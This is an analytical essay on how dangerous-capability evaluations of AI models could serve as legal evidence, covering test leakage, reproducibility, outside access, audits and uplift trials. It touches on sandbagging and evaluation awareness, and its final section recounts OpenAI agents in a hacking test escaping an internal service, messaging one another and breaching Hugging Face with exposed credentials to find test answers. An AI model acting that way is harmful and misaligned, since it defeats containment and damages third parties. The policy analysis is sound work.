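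Published tests also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a flaw that would make a model look safer than it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

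That audit also supports publishing tests, since OpenAI could find the broken tasks only because it could inspect them. A secret test may have just as many, and the people who rely on it can't check. Secrecy also keeps competent evaluators from using a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that its evaluators had no access to the private Virology Capabilities Test and had to rely on weaker evidence. In court, secrecy hurts whichever side can't see the questions, which is the developer if a regulator blocks a release and the victim if the developer relies on a passing result.

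Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding long, messy tasks in the real world, which are harder to train for. But no two runs are quite alike, and they concede that different groups' results may not be comparable. The results can therefore serve as a warning but would be hard to use as a legal threshold.

Most compromises in use mix public and private questions. CAISI's version of the hacking test CVE-Bench combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones on knowledge with both good and bad uses, and private ones on high-risk abilities. Outsiders can repeat the public part, and a large gap between public and private scores is a warning sign that the model may have seen the public questions. Test authors also put passwords on their files or add a "canary string", a unique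 piece of text that developers can use to find the test and exclude it from training data. The canary string works only if developers filter for it.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof may eventually let a developer show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without revealing the model's weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that this still takes a lot of computation for large biological models and can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It would settle disputes about whether the developer reported its score honestly, but not about whether the test was any good.

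Strict liability would avoid much of the problem. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for it partly because a negligence standard may force judges and juries to decipher cutting-edge research. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would still need a test.

In negligence cases, courts can already issue protective orders, which let the other side's experts examine confidential material without publishing it. A legislature could have an independent body write and hold the private questions, replace them regularly, and open the old set and its transcripts to experts on both sides if a case arose. A law that gave weight to these tests would also have to prevent the developer from blocking the body's findings. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public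 information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as "robust formal oversight".

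## Check whether another tester would get the same result

Another laboratory may run the same test on the same model and get a different result, even if the developer used a large token budget, fresh questions and honest scoring. A test is repeatable if one laboratory, using one set-up, gets much the same result each time, and reproducible if a different laboratory does too. Courts need reproducibility more, because the injured party's expert will rarely have the developer's engineers or software, and a pass that only the developer can obtain is weak evidence about the model.

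Jo and Wilson's 2026 paper *Position* contains a formula that helps to explain why a repeatable test may not be reproducible. It breaks down a model's score on one question roughly as follows:

score = θ + s + r + g + ε

Here θ is the model's real ability on that question. The next three terms are shifts caused by the wording of the question (s), technical settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words (r), and surroundings such as the standing instructions the model receives (g). The last term, ε, is chance. A laboratory can average out ε by repeating its test, but s, r and g stay the same each time. They can be detected only when somebody else words the questions or sets up the model differently.

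### How much ten attempts can show

Chance alone can make two laboratories disagree. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a run of failures less likely than one in twenty. The highest success rate they can't rule out is then

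p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

By the same arithmetic, if a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate that high, a developer has to make about as many attempts itself. AISI paid an average of $10 per hacking attempt, and at that price the testing would cost about $3,000 per task. That would be excessive for every task in a large set, but not for the few that best represent the threat.

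Published results often rest on far fewer attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. Even with AISI's later results for both models, the true success rates could lie almost anywhere:

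| Model | Attacks completed | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later post | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

GPT-5.5's extra completion means almost nothing. Even the apparent doubling for Mythos Preview is weak evidence by itself. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts with each would produce a gap of three or more completions about 26% of the time. AISI had better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before.

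These four results prove that the models can complete the attack, because one success is enough. Having few attempts is a bigger problem when a model passes the evaluation by never completing the attack. A model that would complete the attack 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of recording no completions in five attempts. If two laboratories each made five attempts, there is a 44% chance that only one would see a completed attack. With ten attempts each, the chance is still 19%. The laboratories could get these different results without either making a mistake, and an expert for each could testify truthfully in court.

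Testers can learn more from the same attempts by recording partial progress. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A model that reached step 31 in all ten attempts before failing would be much closer to the danger threshold than one that always failed at step 3, but a developer that reported only completed attacks would omit that difference.

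More attempts don't make up for having too few tasks. AISI's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models depend on only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Google DeepMind's pass for Gemini 3 Pro was based on the model solving none of 13 full-attack challenges. If those 13 were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a model that could solve 21% of such attacks. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty could be larger or smaller, and more attempts at the same 13 wouldn't resolve it.

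### Choices that differ between laboratories

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to isolate how much the choice of scaffold changes a score. The experiment gave five models three attempts at each of 139 general-assistant tasks, which involve things like browsing the web and reading files. It compared three scaffolds. The first had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

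On the harder tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, Starace found a gap of 14 points when counting attempts that crashed because of a software defect as failures, and 28 when excluding them. How a laboratory treats crashed attempts can therefore matter as much as which scaffold it chooses, and two laboratories could easily treat them differently without either mentioning it.

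On the harder tasks, Opus gained more from the more structured scaffolds than Anthropic's other models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. A legislator therefore can't assume that testers will disagree less as models improve.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about dangerous-capability tests. GAIA doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. The simplest scaffold had slightly different tools from the others, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which a serious evaluator of hacking ability would not do.

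Other experiments that Starace describes differ on how much the test setup affects results. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Gringras compared six models in four configurations and found that the scaffold had little effect on measures of safe behaviour, as long as the test format stayed the same. This is encouraging because a legislature or standards body can prescribe a format.

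Ndzomga tested 33 scaffolds and found that changing them made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models fairly stable. A legal threshold such as "solves fewer than 20% of these tasks" relies on an absolute score, which may depend on who runs the test. A law could instead require that a model be "no better at these tasks than a model already on the market", which needs only a ranking, with the same laboratory testing both. OpenAI made a comparison like this when it tested its retrained gpt-oss models against its closed model o3. But the older model may have been more dangerous than anyone realised, and a chain of such comparisons could let the real level of danger rise gradually with each release.

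In a lawsuit, each side's expert will probably test the model with a different scaffold, so a difference in their scores won't show that either is dishonest. Before testing, a judge could have the experts agree on a protocol that covers the scaffold, the number of attempts, and how to handle runs that crash or in which the model cheats. If the model passes with the developer's scaffold but not with two other reasonable ones, the pass is mostly due to the scaffold.

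### Joint tests between governments

Governments have started to compare their testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began with a pilot that tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Members documented their methods, debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results.

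In its second exercise, the network tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, and government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools on their own, and included a strand on cybersecurity. Only three members ran that strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

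The cybersecurity strand is the closest of these exercises to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Three testers can discover that they disagree, but they are too few to establish how much laboratories typically disagree, let alone how often they would differ over whether a model passed. The testers in these exercises also cooperated. Debugging code together helps improve a test, but it removes some of the disagreement that a reproducibility trial is meant to measure. In a strict trial, each laboratory would receive the same model and written instructions, work alone, and submit its result before seeing anyone else's. Other industries routinely run such trials, which they call ring trials.

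There is very little evidence on how often competent laboratories disagree about whether a model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation. An expert therefore can't give a well-supported number to a judge, or to a legislator deciding whether courts should presume that a developer took reasonable care. The tests still have some value, and the expert can describe several reasons why results might differ, but can only guess at their combined effect.

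Laboratories can't repeat each other's work without knowing the settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full stated when the evaluation took place, which matters because companies update and replace models quickly. Of the papers they examined in full that covered models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, though this setting can greatly affect the score.

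The audit covered academic papers, and developers' own safety reports may be better or worse. But the audit also matters in court because experts cite academic papers. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A developer's expert could cite several such papers as evidence that AI can't do something when they show only that older or cheaper models couldn't.

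Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting an evaluation. Completing it takes almost no effort, so under the Hand formula a developer has little excuse for being unable to say which version it tested, when, and with which settings.

### What an outsider needs in order to check

Even a complete list of settings is of limited use to an outsider who can't run the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

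| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; use a helpful-only version; switch safety filters off | System prompt, available tools, broad contents of the training data, how the safeguards work, and short assertions about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
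| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on their own data; change how it chooses words; see the probabilities it assigns to them | Detailed descriptions of its tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine and alter the model's internal activity | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and the design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days |

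Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the European code of practice: "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". The code doesn't specify what access each standard requires, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers today.

An outside tester with AL1 access can run its own test but can't properly rerun the developer's. To do that, it would need the number of attempts and the method, which come with AL2, and the scaffold and transcripts, which come only with AL3. If the two results differ, neither the tester nor a court can tell whether the model, the settings or chance is responsible. With AL1 access, the tester also can't train the model on a correct demonstration, which is the best available check for sandbagging.

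The assertions at AL1 can be very brief. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is better than none, and it would help an injured party if it were false. But it doesn't show how closely the results matched, and two weak tests can produce the same result.

Evaluators have often had less time than any of the three levels would allow. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and can't rerun the ones that go wrong. In early 2026, no company appeared to have given outsiders more than the 20 business days the code suggests, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues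 had only public information, so companies may have given more access than they disclosed.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model could leak, and someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Giving evaluators more time also delays the release, and the model may change in the meantime, so the version they tested may not be the one released. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, and using expiring accounts and confidentiality agreements. Other industries use similar methods to give auditors confidential material. These precautions take staff time, but secrecy is weak grounds for refusing outside checks if a company also wants legal credit for passing its evaluations.

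An outsider also needs the right version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name, and concluded that abilities can increase sharply without a new release. A lawsuit may begin years after the developer has replaced the model, so the developer should keep a copy of the version it tested and the one it released, along with the scaffold. Records alone would let an expert criticise the test but not repeat it. Storing these files is cheap compared with training a frontier model, although keeping them secure is harder.

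### Auditors and their terms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the whole company as well as the model. The auditors would verify the developer's safety claims using non-public information, which could include model internals, training records and interviews with staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, in which auditors see more and rely less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

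A law that fully protected companies from liability for passing an evaluation would rely on their results even though, according to people who favour auditing, nobody can currently rule out that a company has seriously misled its auditor. Financial auditors can miss fraud too, but a clean audit doesn't make a company immune from lawsuits over its accounts.

Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. They would standardise auditors' terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, make people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They want policymakers to create a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Every audit would state its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true. This last proposal is especially useful to a court, since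 a certificate from March may describe a model that the developer has modified several times by June.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing may be premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the objection is strongest. A claim that a model solved none of 13 hacking challenges is much easier to check, but confirming that score wouldn't show that the model is safe enough to release.

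Anthropic has gone further than AL1 in at least some respects. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should have expertise in how tests go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic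 about becoming an evaluator.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work under less generous terms. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). A developer has better evidence of care if it corrects its reasoning after outside criticism than if it only hires a reviewer.

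METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies. The companies are easier to compare because one evaluator looked at all four over the same month, so its habits affected every assessment. But the exercise doesn't show whether a different evaluator would have reached the same conclusions.

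The next review appeared on 20 October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

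In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and gave this as METR's best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

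In a negligence case, both sides could quote this review. The developer would point to the agreement that the risk was low. The injured party would reply that the reviewers found the investigation inadequate, which is what matters for breach. The injured party's argument should carry more weight with a judge, at least if better methods might have revealed the kind of harm that occurred. The favourable conclusion also depends on the model's limited capabilities, so it becomes less reliable with each more capable model.

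Jurkovic and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they did not try to reproduce the results and had to take the evidence largely on trust. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, because the reviewers had begun work before the new arrangement. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

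*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) was METR's first work with high access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

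A reader of the public version therefore has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but the reader still can't reproduce the result. An injured party would be in a better position than the public, because her lawyer could use the table to identify which evidence to request, and a court could compel Anthropic to disclose it to her experts under a protective order.

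Access didn't remove disagreement either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and extensive other non-public data, so poor access alone can't explain the disagreement. Deciding whether a model has crossed this kind of threshold requires judgment about what the evidence means, and competent people who have seen much the same evidence can disagree.

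A jury that treats a pass as evidence of care can hear from both METR and Anthropic and decide whom to believe, but a statute that grants a presumption or a shield for passing has to specify whose reading of the results counts. If the statute leaves that decision to the developer, as SB 3444 would have done, a borderline model will tend to pass.

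## Check whether the score says anything about real harm

A test may measure the wrong thing even if the developer drew out its model's full ability, ruled out sandbagging and cheating, and had another laboratory confirm the score. Evaluations use stand-in tasks because nobody can stage a real harm such as an epidemic as a test. Validity is the extent to which a score on those tasks supports a conclusion about the real harm. Tasks that leave out the hard parts of an attack may make a harmless model look dangerous, while a dangerous model may pass if the tasks leave out the parts where it helps most.

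### Biology questions and biology laboratories

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written biology questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LABBench2* (2026) offers more than 1,900 new tasks to replace an older question set, because models had neared the maximum score or passed human level on parts of the old set.

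But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that the main obstacle for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge. A written question can't test whether someone can keep cells alive for a week. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which they compare how well people do with a model to how well others do with only the internet.

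Two of these trials appeared in February 2026, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to work on at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts also took, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The trial was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without LLMs.

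In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 with access to models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with models was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

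Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks and the people. In the laboratory, models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. A specialist might have caught those mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Even on the written problems, models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

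The laboratory trial doesn't prove that models give novices no practical help, though a developer could cite it as proof that its own model gives none. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

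The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials, but they had only four hours of training in using models and couldn't ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Other evidence suggests that models help more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI checked this in a real laboratory, and its internal studies also found that novices using a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

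A result for novices may not hold for anyone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If a biology graduate misuses a model, the developer's trial on novices provides little evidence of whether the model helped.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is informed guesswork, but a court has little else to connect a laboratory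 score to a probability of harm.

### Who sets the threshold, and how

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tried to define dangerous uplift precisely. They had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a pre-release model, some used only the internet, and some used one and then the other. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced. Nobody carried out a plan, so the results depend on the experts' guesses about what would have worked.

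The study counted uplift as "material" only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The rise also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to improve an old one. Only the radiological plans met this test. The model gave no material uplift in biology, although experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the model-assisted plans, above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. Amazon then added safeguards against radiological misuse, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it.

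Each extra condition makes it easier for a model to pass. In chemistry, the model's help with the practical side of existing plans came close to the threshold, and a looser rule might have counted it. The researchers set some thresholds, including the 10% for expert-level instruction, in discussion with experts. That is a reasonable way to start, but other experts might have chosen 5% or 20%.

A rule that lets a model pass whenever a trial finds no statistically significant uplift has a worse flaw: it rewards small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before launching its model Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a competitor's model, to help them plan how to reconstruct a virus. Those using Beam scored lower, but the report states that the result is not statistically significant and covers only one pathogen. Reflection's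 laboratory trials are at an early stage.

A better rule would set a legal limit on uplift and require the trial to rule out anything larger. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not pass, because its interval extends to 2.62. A trial with similar success rates would need roughly 1,000 participants to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the model made no difference. An easier task would require fewer participants but would resemble the real threat less.

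Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. An update may improve a threshold, since early ones were often vague. A court should still ask whether the model would have passed under the old threshold, and whether the developer changed it before seeing the results.

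### Trials that arrive late

Laboratory and hacking trials take months to plan, run and analyse, and companies release new models in the meantime. In a hacking trial for UK AISI, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) gave half of 157 participants access to models for a set of challenges. On the easiest of three complete attacks, models raised novices' success rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model, and most uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Half of the participants with models also ran into refusals, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

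| Trial | Participants and task | Effect of having a model | Age of the models at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | About 9 months for Claude Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; eight weeks of laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24 to 2.62) | 6 months for the newest; nearly 8 or more for those available from the start |
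| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people; hacking challenges | Mostly not statistically significant | More than 9 months for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts; written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Unnamed model, tested before release |

The hacking trial came out in May 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better at hacking than any model in the trial. A developer releasing a model today could not reasonably rely on any of the first three trials as evidence about that model. The trials are more useful for showing how far scores on written tests can differ from practical results. That gap may be closing too, because newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held novices back.

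The Amazon study and Reflection's small trial show that a developer can run a human trial on its own model before release. Participants in both wrote plans, which is much quicker than doing laboratory work but doesn't test most of the skill that laboratory work requires.

### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology, because a simulated computer network behaves much like a real one. But models keep reaching the top of the scale. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's single-skill hacking suite on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the limit.

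Researchers call such a test saturated. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI's results can't show whether the models would fail at something that takes a week. A model passes a dangerous-capability evaluation only if it fails at something, and these models can do almost every task in the suite. Saturated tests also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked alike partly because many of the first tests used to compare them were nearly saturated.

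Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and the practical gain in finding them is much less clear. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model, recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

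This uncertainty affects causation as well as breach. If an attacker could have found the same flaw just as easily with last year's model, the developer will argue that releasing the new model made no difference. A high score on exploiting flaws doesn't refute that argument.

In AISI's simulated corporate attack, the network has no defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. For now, a completed attack shows what a model can do to a small, badly protected company, but not necessarily to a bank. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

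### When a developer can no longer rule an ability out

Google DeepMind had a harder test ready for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer that can't write one in time has to rely more on expert judgment and safeguards.

Anthropic has relied on both. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the novel-weapons threshold, then released the public version, Fable 5, with "almost all biology queries" blocked as a precaution. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty, and kept the same biology safeguards. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and pointed out that the newest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from May, before Mythos 5 came out.

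This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, and more careful than treating a borderline result as a clear pass. It also changes what the developer has to prove in court. If the release was reasonable because the safeguards would stop misuse, how well they worked matters much more than the capability score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another release of one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. A capability test gives the same result for both, although the risk of misuse depends heavily on who can use each one.

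### What a release test leaves out

Safeguards can change after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. That may well have been the right decision, but anyone who had judged the June release acceptable because it blocked almost all biology would have had to reassess the August version. Users can also add new tools to a model, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology software that makes fewer of the errors that held back their participants.

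Tests also cover only the threats someone thought to include. Amazon's biological scenario specified one kind of attacker, one agent and one target, and Reflection's trial used a single virus. Evaluators have to narrow the question somehow, but a pass is then evidence only about the scenario tested and ones much like it.

Testers usually score each run of a model separately, so they can miss what many copies achieve together. A test completed just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during training, testing or use by the company's own staff. Anthropic's August risk report addresses some unreleased models and describes a review before internal use. The July 2026 case of an OpenAI research model shows why such a review is needed.

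### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to May. OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own with software tools, could download software through a shared internal service. Some couldn't get files they needed for training tasks, so they began leaving requests on the service for other agents to read. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

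On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The incident managers had not yet realized that the agents were passing messages to one another.

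A day later, agents found another way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into its live systems using login details that people had accidentally exposed online. They shared what they found, including stolen credentials, so agents in separate test runs could build on one another's work. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

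Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. On 16 July it announced the breach and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

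An internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had made no release decision about the prototype, so a passed evaluation could not have supported one. The harm came from the evaluation itself, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Good elicitation requires this, but a developer that tests a dangerous model more thoroughly also has to contain it better.

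In a negligence claim, a court would probably focus on the warnings. After the alarm on 27 June and the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, OpenAI had reason to think another escape was much more likely than it had assumed. Keeping the tests suspended until it understood what had happened would have caused some delay. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Negligence doesn't require malicious intent, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI lacked. The type of loss might be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face, because it is harder to recover damages in negligence for investigation costs and copied code than for physical damage.

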